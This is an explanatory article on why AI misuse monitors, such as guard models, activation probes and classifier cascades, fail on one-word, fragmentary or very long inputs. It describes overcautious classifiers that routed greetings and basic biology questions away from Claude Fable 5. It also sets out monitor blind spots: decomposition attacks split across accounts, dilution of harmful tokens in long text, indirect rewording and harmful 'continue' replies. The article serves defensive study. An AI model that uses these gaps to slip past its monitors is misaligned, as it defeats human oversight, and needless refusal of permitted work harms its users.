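# How monitors of language models fail on very short and fragmentary inputs

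## What does a monitor read, and when is there too little to judge?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse help with serious harm, such as an attack on a computer network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at Google DeepMind, notes that this training is not robust enough to rely on. Developers therefore add monitors, which are systems that read a model's traffic or internal state and score it for misuse. A high score may stop the reply or trigger a slower, more careful check.

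Monitors do best when a request names the harm explicitly, and worse when the text is very short or comes in pieces. Examples include a one-word message, a harmful question scattered through a long document, and a harmful project split into a dozen ordinary-looking questions. These failures have different causes, so a fix for one can fail to help with another.

### The kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small one. Its input starts with a paragraph defining safe and unsafe responses and a list of 27 policy categories, followed by the user's prompt and the response being judged. The definitions settle cases that the word "unsafe" alone would leave unclear. For instance, a response that refuses and then complies counts as unsafe, and academic or defensive discussion counts as safe.

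An activation probe works on numbers instead of text. For every token, the unit of text that a language model processes (often a word or part of one), the model computes a long list of values known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies each token's activations x by learned weights w and averages over the n tokens of the input:

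score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

The third option is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model that receives instructions and the text to be judged and returns a verdict. It handles unfamiliar material better, but running a comparably capable model over all traffic could double the cost of the service. Developers therefore often build cascades, in which a cheap monitor decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on cyber misuse, a cascade that called the language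 model less than 10% of the time missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the catch rate is the share of harmful items flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the conversations they had labelled high-stakes (a broader class than misuse), and their best language-model monitor caught 55%.

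Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUC. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no service could use in practice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports that a probe on a tool-using model reached an AUC of 0.92 at predicting whether the model would carry out instructions planted in its tools' output. Yet at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 harmful cases. Gao had set 40 harmful cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the zero is not a precise estimate, but it does show that a monitor with a high AUC can still miss harmful cases at a given threshold. A threshold can also produce more false alarms on new data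 than it was set to allow. Two of Gao's monitors, set to raise false alarms on 10% of harmless cases, raised them on 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases.

### The unit of judgement

Each of these rates requires a unit of judgement, which is whatever receives one verdict. The smallest unit is the token. The streaming version of the guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies each token of a reply as it is generated. Many guards judge one message, usually the user's prompt. An exchange classifier judges the model's output together with the input that produced it. A cumulative monitor also reads earlier messages in the same conversation, and a stateful defence keeps a record across conversations or accounts.

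A monitor can score a different unit of text from the one that was labelled. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) label whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but their probes update a score token by token. They designed the training so that a probe can confidently score the opening of a reply as harmless even if later text makes the exchange harmful. That score may well be right for the opening alone.

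Changing the unit also changes the error rates. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each item, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over n items is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Gao calculates this as about 23% for five items, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A monitor with a tolerable false-alarm rate per message may therefore interrupt a large share of long, harmless conversations.

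### Where the evidence is

With the unit in mind, the situations in which a monitor has too little to go on fall into three groups.

Sometimes a monitor has only a few-token input, roughly one to ten tokens, and no other text to read until the model starts to answer. Reading the prompt more closely doesn't help if it is a single common noun.

The evidence may instead be scattered across one prompt or one conversation. The service then has everything needed for a correct verdict, but the monitor fails because it judges too small a unit or because harmless material obscures the evidence.

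Or the evidence may lie scattered over separate requests, perhaps in different sessions or under different accounts. A misuser who works this way is carrying out a decomposition attack. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, set it apart from a jailbreak, which tries to force a forbidden answer out of the model. In a decomposition attack each answer can be permissible, and the harm comes from what somebody can infer from the answers together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the idea formally. Let h be a harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ a series of requests. The series is a decomposition of h if

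q₁, …, qₖ together achieve h, and no single qᵢ achieves h.

This is a problem for any monitor that judges each message separately. If the policy permits every qᵢ, even a flawless monitor of this kind would pass all k of them, and each decision would be correct under the policy. The operator can't simply tighten the policy, because the pieces are usually things that harmless people ask for too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a task only if the service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot finish it unaided, and each piece is a request that a monitor ought to allow on its own.

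### A worked example

How much a monitor can infer from a piece of text depends on how rare misuse is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this point about computer security with a medical example. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Healthy people are so numerous that the 1% of them who test positive outnumber the sick people who do.

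The same arithmetic, Bayes' rule, applies to requests. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, so the odds of harm before anyone reads it are 1 to 9,999. Reading the text multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful user is to write that text than a harmless user is.

| What the monitor has read | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
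|---|---|---|
| Text equally likely from either kind of user | 1 | 0.01% |
| One fragment, five times likelier from harmful users | 5 | about 0.05% |
| Five such fragments, if independent | 5⁵ = 3,125 | about 24% |
| An explicit request, 100,000 times likelier from harmful users | 100,000 | about 91% |

In the row for five fragments, all five count as one case with the same starting odds. A single fragment is real evidence, but about 2,000 harmless users still send it for every harmful one, so blocking everyone who sends it would be hard to defend.

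The probability of harm depends heavily on the starting rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict misconduct before it happens, assumes that 8% of queries are malicious. At that rate, the single fragment would put the probability of harm at about 30%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even a decent monitor's flag is weak evidence. A monitor with a catch rate of 43% and a false-positive rate of 1% would be right about once in 230 flags. Developers therefore give false alarms a lot of weight. Kramár and colleagues count an error on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they choose thresholds, and Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

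### What a better classifier cannot do

Improving the classifier would not change the top row of the table. If harmful and harmless users are equally likely to send a text, reading it should not change the monitor's estimate that the user is harmful. Sun and colleagues make the corresponding argument for decomposition using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no computation on data can add information about where the data came from. Classifier scores and activations are both computed from the requests, so they cannot reveal whether the same person is collecting the answers unless the requests do.

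Gao shows that probes face the same limit, even though they look inside the model. When the activations are a fixed function of the text, they contain, in principle, no information beyond what is in the whole text. A probe may still extract that information with less compute or more effectively. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They trained some monitors on a model's original run and others on replays with changed wording or formatting. Using the original run improved AUC by at most 0.014 over the best of the replays. The monitors had to tell whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer, which is a different task from spotting misuse, so the result is only indirect evidence about misuse monitors.

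Monitors also miss many harmful inputs that do contain enough evidence to judge. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared 647 harmful requests in three wordings each, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Further training on such rewordings raised another guard's catch rate from 24% to 89% on the requests that the target model would have answered, so the evidence was already in the text and the guard had not learned to use it.

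Adding more monitors was a poor substitute for that training. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them, while all seven combined missed 184 at the same 1% false alarm rate. The monitors all read the same words and tended to miss the same requests.

### Joining the right pieces

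In the example, the probability rises from 0.05% to 24% only if the monitor links the five fragments. If three appear in one conversation and two in another, and nothing connects the conversations, the probabilities are about 1.2% for the first and 0.25% for the second. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If five harmless strangers each send one of the fragments and a service treats them as one user, it arrives at 24% with no misuser present. Sun and colleagues describe how splitting an attack across records can let it pass, and how merging unrelated harmless requests can make them look like an attack and lead to false blocks.

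Even with perfect joining, 24% is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios assumes that harmless users who send one fragment are no more likely to send the next. But a student of network security who asks about one weakness will probably ask about several, and the later questions repeat much of the information in the first. Suppose (again an invented figure) that a harmful user is only 1.5 times as likely as a harmless one to send each fragment after the first. The five fragments together then raise the probability that the user is harmful to only about 0.25%, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure.

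Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on harmless conversations of this sort. These were synthetic exchanges about security, written to resemble attacks that build up over several turns, but they never turned malicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted monitor, flagged 19.67% of them, against 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. It also flagged 14.09% of single harmless questions about security, so most of the increase over ordinary short prompts was present even when the monitor had only one question to read.

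Dependence between requests can occasionally help the defender. Some combinations of requests are much rarer among harmless users than the individual requests would suggest, because few innocent projects need all of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes something like this in biology. In a passage that the news site Common Dreams quotes, the company writes that sophisticated actors get help through interactions that look plausibly beneficial individually but can give clear warning signs when an analyst considers them in context.

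## What happens when the whole message is one word or a few tokens?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the general public. It came with new classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. By the next day, users were complaining that this happened to messages of one to three words.

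*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in The Register, describes the best-known case. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5's classifier fired on the first turn of essentially every session he opened in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, wrote that Fable 5 had flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

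Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also went to the weaker model, though it received a normal answer when asked again soon afterwards. The developer Osmani got the weaker model with "What is a cell?", and Silicon Canals reports that journalists got it with "What are mitochondria". The classifiers were looking for biology, which these questions are about, but a greeting has nothing to do with biology and needs a different explanation.

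### Was it the word "hello!"?

Claude Code sent Famulare's one word as part of a much longer request. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the program combines the user's message with a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), definitions of the tools the model can use, a file of project notes and any earlier conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains, so text the user never typed can cause a flag.

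The pattern of the flags also suggests that "hello!" was not the trigger. If it had been, sessions that opened with something else should mostly have passed, but nearly all of Famulare's sessions failed on the first turn.

Famulare blamed the text that Claude Code attaches to each request. The fullest account of his reasoning is in *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by hyrax.dev, a company that sells code-review software. The classifier flagged a bare "hello" in six consecutive sessions, and he concluded that it was scoring the system prompt, the tool definitions and the names of the outside data services he had connected. One of those names included the words "Global Burden of Disease", which a classifier could well score as biology.

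A small test by an unnamed outsider, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, lends this some support. It sent 120 harmless exam questions through Claude Code, each in a separate run. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so Claude Code's standard text was not enough to cause a flag, at least in that version and on that day. Material specific to Famulare's account, such as the names of his data services, is therefore the likelier cause.

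Anthropic's *Model configuration* documentation describes the same mechanism in general terms. The first request of a session can be flagged before the user sends anything unusual, because it carries information about the user's workspace. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, a guide from June, repeats this explanation, so it dates from the month of the launch. Anthropic also offers a partial check, a "safe mode" that starts Claude Code without the user's notes, add-ons and connected services. If "hello!" is flagged only outside safe mode, the customisations are the cause. If it is flagged in both modes, the cause could still be the names of the user's folders, which safe mode does not remove.

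Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed a cause for Famulare's case, and it is unclear whether every flagged greeting had the same cause. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a second bug report in which a developer typed "hi". Fable 5 replied with a greeting, and then the conversation switched to the weaker model. Several users reproduced the problem. Because the switch came after the reply, a check on the reply or the whole exchange may have triggered it, rather than a check on the user's message alone.

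If Famulare was right, his case is a false positive on a long input that happened to contain a very short message, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier misclassifies greetings. But it does show a difficulty with short messages, which is that the less the user types, the larger the share of the monitor's input that comes from elsewhere. A detailed question about a spreadsheet might have offset the name of a disease database, but one word could hardly do so.

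### A broad rule for biology

The flags on protein and cells have a simpler explanation. Anthropic had deliberately routed most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a classifier that flagged "What is protein?" had identified the subject correctly. If the flag was a mistake, it was because the rule covered too much.

Anthropic gave several reasons for blocking such a wide range of questions. Its older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. It was concerned about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Much of that work is dual use, meaning the same question can help a drug developer or somebody designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that waiting for a more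 precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

The company said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests, but that they would flag something in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, and it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, a rate of 5% per session would mean a flag on about one request in 400.

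An average like this can hide large differences between users. Famulare's rate was close to 100%. In the seconds0 test, the classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry, 8 of 15 on college medicine and none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The tester stresses that high-school biology did worse than virology, but with 15 questions in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. Both the test and the 5% figure can be accurate, since most people don't use a programming tool to study biology.

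Anthropic soon conceded that it had been too strict. In a statement that Claburn added to his article, a spokesperson said the company was working to reduce false positives for biological research. On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

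Everyday questions about health and schoolwork should now pass far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, so it knowingly blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. By September it counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates and was charging for blocked biology requests.

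The 85% figure measures the fall in flags, however, and both the rules and the classifier had changed. Some of the fall came from Anthropic allowing more, and some presumably from the classifier making fewer mistakes. The announcement does not separate the two or give results for very short messages.

### Trigger words

Many users assumed the classifiers were reacting to particular words. Osmani thought anything containing the letters "bio" would cause a flag, but Osmani's example, "dependency", does not contain those letters. Guessing at a trigger from outside is unreliable. Researchers can do better by changing one feature of the text at a time.

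Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on collections of harmful and harmless prompts, using the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at the last token of each prompt. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections.

The researchers then tried a much cruder classifier, called naive Bayes, on the same task. It counts runs of one to three consecutive words, known as n-grams. Its only information about meaning is how often each n-gram appears in harmful and in harmless examples. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% in most tests.

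When a word counter nearly matches a probe, word counts are enough to do well on the test, so a high score is poor evidence that the probe detects harm. The probe may still be using something other than word counts. Results on unfamiliar datasets gave more reason for doubt. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 99.4% of the time on the kind of data it had been trained on, but caught none of the harmful prompts in another standard dataset.

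Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts, replacing the dangerous content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should let the cleaned prompts through, but accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. For one Gemma model it dropped from 99.0% to 24.4%, so the probe flagged about three in four of the harmless rewrites.

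The probes still flagged the cleaned prompts, which no longer contained the alarming words, so in this case they must have been reacting to something else. Wang and colleagues identify it as the phrasing typical of harmful requests. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%.

The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in the XSTest dataset that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a program). They had evidently learned two shortcuts, one based on phrasing and one on vocabulary. A one-word message has almost no phrasing, so only the vocabulary shortcut applies.

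The study is a limited guide to commercial monitors. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each collection, and the harmless prompts were often written in a different style from the harmful ones, which makes it easy for a probe to learn the style. Training on harmless prompts with the same words and phrasing as the harmful ones would presumably help, as Anthropic's more detailed rules appear to have done.

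Larger models can make the same kind of mistake. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 grade replies for harmful content and compared the grades with human labels. It attributed 43.5% of the 329 errors it examined to alarming words, and 47.1% involved educational or explanatory text.

Relying on individual words can make a monitor miss attacks as well as raise false alarms. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences against jailbreaks and other malicious prompts. One was a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) whose only input was the individual words and punctuation marks in the prompt. On familiar collections of prompts, it caught 61.8% of the malicious ones, with an AUC of 0.99. On unfamiliar collections, it caught 39.6%, with an AUC of 0.951.

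The precision figures that Zizzo and colleagues report imply that it raised only about six false alarms on 9,543 harmless prompts in the first test, and about two on 10,327 in the second. A strict threshold kept false alarms low but caused many misses. The harmless prompts were also mostly ordinary instructions, questions and chats, which probably contained few alarming words. Zizzo and colleagues' simpler classifiers did well, which they take to mean either that the public collections cover enough kinds of attack for such classifiers to compete, or that the collections are too limited to show what more sophisticated defences can do.

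### Why one word counts for more when it stands alone

Naive Bayes gives the clearest view of the arithmetic. It applies Bayes' rule one word at a time:

odds after reading = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the likelihood ratio for word i, estimated from the training examples. In an invented example, an alarming word might have a ratio of 30, and an ordinary word that is slightly more common in harmless text might have a ratio of 0.9. Ordinary words around the alarming one dilute its effect.

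| Ordinary words around the alarming one | Combined ratio | Probability of harm, starting from 50% | Probability of harm, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.3 | 56% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 13% | 0.002% |

When an alarming word is the whole message, it alone determines the result. Each ordinary word added to the message lowers the estimate a little, and 50 of them outweigh the alarming one. Real monitors are less simple, since a guard model can interpret words in combination. But a probe that averages its token scores dilutes the alarming word's score in a similar way.

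The last two columns show a second problem. Researchers often train classifiers on data with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If such a classifier is not adjusted for ordinary use, where misuse is rare, it would give the lone word a 97% chance of being harmful instead of 0.3%. An operator can compensate by raising the threshold, but a threshold high enough to let through every lone alarming word may also let through some short requests that are harmful.

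A monitor should let most single-word messages through. Someone who types "cancer" could be a patient, a student or a person who pressed return too early. The model would naturally ask what they want to know, and their answer gives the monitor more text to assess.

### "Yes" and "continue"

A short message can also look harmless when it isn't. Suppose a model has given the first part of some dangerous instructions and asks whether to go on. If the user replies "yes", that word completes a harmful exchange, even though it is harmless in itself and people constantly send it in harmless conversations.

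If harmful and harmless users are equally likely to type "yes", a monitor that reads nothing else can do no better than chance. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would miss 99% of the harmful cases. The evidence that could separate the two groups is in the earlier messages and the reply, which is one reason to use exchange classifiers.

Data on messages this short are scarce, but Hu and colleagues measured something related. Human annotators rated 1,250 prompts and the replies to them from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with content filters switched off. In 40 cases the reply was more harmful than the prompt, and in 32 of those the annotators had rated the prompt safe. A service that checked replies only after a suspicious prompt would have missed those 32 of the 141 harmful replies, though 29 of the 32 were at the lowest level of harm. Each conversation had only one turn, so the data don't include cases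 where a user says "yes" to an earlier offer.

A monitor that reads enough of the earlier messages to catch a harmful "continue" can also block a harmless one. yurukusa (2026), an independent guide for Claude users, explains why Claude might block a harmless "ok" or "continue" after a first false positive. The program resends the whole conversation with each new message, including the material that caused the first flag. The guide was last updated a few days before Fable 5 came out, but the same applies to that model. Anthropic warns that users who switch back to Fable 5 after a flag may trigger another one if the original request is still in the conversation.

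Users' reports are harder to interpret because, after a flag, Claude Code stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If a user sends "ok" and Opus answers, the cause may be a flag from several messages earlier, not a new decision about "ok".

### How much has anyone measured?

Published error rates for inputs of one to ten tokens seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues, Zizzo and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues combine prompts of all lengths in their main results, and most of those prompts are complete requests. The median prompt in Hu and colleagues' dataset is 21 tokens long. The seconds0 test used full exam questions with their answer choices.

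XSTest comes closest to testing messages this short. Its question about the Python process has only six words, so the false-positive rates of 40–80% are probably based on at least some inputs of only a few tokens. But XSTest is designed to probe exaggerated caution, so its harmless questions contain alarming words. The results cannot be applied to "hi", "yes" or "thanks".

The complaints about Fable 5 don't provide a rate either. People usually post about a greeting only when a service blocks it, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a rate from those posts without knowing how many users typed the same thing and had no trouble. The classifiers were also changing, as the second answer to "What is protein?" suggests.

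A benchmark that includes each distinct prompt once can understate how often a monitor wrongly flags first messages. Huge numbers of people type "hi", and a monitor that reads only the message will normally give all of them the same verdict. If "hi" made up 2% of first messages (an invented figure), wrongly flagging it would by itself bring the false-positive rate on first messages to about 2%, but the benchmark would show one error among thousands. A mistake on a long prompt affects perhaps a single user, because few people send the same one. To get a realistic rate, testers would have to weight each short message by how often people send it, and repeat the test with the extra text that programs such as Claude Code attach.

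## Why do activation probes depend on the length of the input?

An activation probe scores each token, but a service needs one decision about the whole input. The rule for combining the token scores is the main reason a probe can work well on three hundred tokens and badly on three, or the reverse. The length of the training examples also matters, as does the unusual way language models process the first token of any text.

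### From token scores to one verdict

A language model processes text in layers, and a probe often reads just one of them, typically near the middle. The simple probe described earlier, which multiplies each token's activations by a list of learned weights w, is a linear probe. With hₜ for the activations at token t, and one further number b that shifts every score by the same amount, its score at that token is

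sₜ = w·hₜ + b

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations across tokens and then score the average. For a linear probe, this gives the same score as scoring each token and averaging the scores.

Averaging, or mean pooling, is only one way to turn token scores into a verdict. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's score. This can work because the model builds each token's activations partly from the tokens before it, so the final ones may reflect the whole text. Wang and colleagues used last-token pooling in the probes they tested on trigger words. Maximum pooling keeps the highest score anywhere in the input. A rolling-window probe averages the scores in each run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

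With learned attention, the probe has a second list of weights, q, which sets how much each token counts:

weight of token t = exp(q·hₜ) / [exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)]

The probe's output is a weighted average of the token scores. The probe can learn to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but the weights always add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little weight from the others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a three-token message has scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and the 2.0 marks something harmful. The table compares this message with longer inputs that contain the same harmful token and in which all the other tokens score 0.1. Suppose also that learned attention gives the harmful token 100 times as much weight as any other.

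| Pooling rule | 3 tokens | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Learned attention | 1.96 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Taking the mean almost entirely dilutes the contribution of one harmful token among 299 others. Learned attention dilutes it more slowly, but by 10,000 tokens it has nearly the same problem. The rolling window's score is steady once the input is longer than the window. Below ten tokens, the rolling window behaves like a mean (assuming that it shrinks to fit), so its score still depends on length for these short inputs.

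Another rule keeps a running score and reports the highest value it reaches. At each token, the running score becomes the average of that token's score and the previous running score. In the version Kramár and colleagues describe, the running score starts at zero, so a one-token message would get half its token's score. A message of five tokens with equal scores would get 97% of that score. A threshold suited to ordinary prompts would therefore be too strict for a single word, though Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

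In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared last-token, mean and learned-attention pooling on one Llama model and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

### What one threshold costs

The table shows only harmful inputs, so it leaves out the false alarms that make the maximum less than ideal. Harmless tokens sometimes get high scores by accident, and a longer text contains more tokens that could. If each token has a 0.01% chance of an accidental high score and the errors are independent, a maximum rule wrongly flags 0.03% of harmless three-token inputs, 3% of 300-token inputs and 63% of 10,000-token inputs. Errors in real text tend to cluster, so the rate would rise more slowly with length, but it would still rise.

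Suppose the operator wants false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. If they choose the threshold using three-token inputs, each token can have a 0.33% chance of a spurious score. That threshold would cause false alarms on 63% of harmless 300-token inputs and practically every harmless 10,000-token input. If they choose the threshold using 10,000-token inputs, only about one token per million can have a spurious score. False alarms on three-token messages would then fall to 0.0003%, but the monitor would miss short harmful messages that a much lower threshold could have caught with few extra false alarms.

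With mean pooling, false alarms are instead concentrated on short inputs, because an average of three noisy numbers varies much more than an average of 300. Suppose harmless token scores average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and vary independently. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.29 over three tokens and 0.029 over 300. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 1% false-positive rate needs a threshold of about 0.77 for three tokens and 0.17 for 300. Using 0.17 for all inputs would flag about 40% of harmless three-token messages, while using 0.77 would miss even the harmful three-token message in the table, which scored 0.73.

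Separate thresholds for different lengths would fix the false-positive rates, but they could not recover evidence that the pooling rule has averaged away. The harmful 300-token input in the table scored 0.11, which is still below the 0.17 threshold for its own length.

### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the memory of the training chips. They also chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by placing a request before, after or between large bodies of code.

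| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest running score | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window with learned attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
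| Learned attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

MultiMax is the study's version of maximum pooling. It has several scoring units, called heads, and adds together each head's maximum score over the tokens. The results closely match the arithmetic. Averaging missed nearly all the long attacks, and learned attention missed most of them. The 20-head maximum caught every one but also flagged four in five harmless long prompts. If spurious scores were independent, about two per million tokens would be enough to cause that many false alarms.

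A ten-head MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts and missed 0.4% of the long attacks, so the 82.1% figure is not typical of all maximum rules. Results for this family also varied a lot with the random starting point of training, so the difference between ten and twenty heads may be partly due to chance.

Rolling windows gave a much better balance, and Kramár and colleagues chose them for further tests. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well and did not make the probe noticeably worse at catching short attacks, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

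Pooling cannot explain every failure on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used as a prompted monitor with no pooling step of this kind, missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones.

The study is only indirect evidence about inputs of a few tokens. It counts any attack under 10,000 tokens as "short" and does not report separate error rates for one-sentence questions and prompts of several pages. A window that works well on both 5,000 and 900,000 tokens may still behave differently on three tokens.

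### When the reference examples are too short

A monitor can depend on length even without a pooling rule. kNNGuard, a monitor that needs no training, compares each new prompt with 100 reference prompts, 50 allowed and 50 rejected. It takes the last token's activations at nine layers and finds the 13 most similar reference prompts at each layer. The verdict comes from a weighted vote in which closer matches count for more. A second branch does the same with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate, smaller model produces to summarise a text's meaning.

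Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, gave the monitor reference prompts of at most 256 tokens and tested it on short, medium and long inputs. One task was to spot harmful content. The other was to spot hallucinations, meaning answers that a source passage did not support. These are the AUCs of the activation branch:

| Task and model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
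|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Harmful content, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Hallucinations, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Hallucinations, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

On long inputs, the AUCs ranged from 0.513 to 0.598, not far above guessing. The embedding branch detected harmful content in the same prompts much better, with AUCs of 0.811 and 0.758, even though it read only their first 256 tokens. The texts it compared were similar in length, and in this dataset the harmful subject was usually clear from the start.

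Ronchetti then added a second bank of reference prompts longer than 512 tokens and used it for every input above 256 tokens. On long inputs, the average AUC for harmful content rose from 0.554 to 0.722. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the average AUC further, to 0.828. Much of the loss on this task therefore came from the mismatch in length and from relying on a single position.

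Length is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination results. The long bank raised the AUC on long inputs only from 0.556 to 0.607. Its passages also came from different collections than the short bank's, so the subject matter changed along with the length. Ronchetti measured how closely the average activations of harmless test inputs resembled those of the harmless reference prompts. On both models, the resemblance was weakest for medium inputs and slightly stronger for long ones. A steady drift with length would not produce this pattern.

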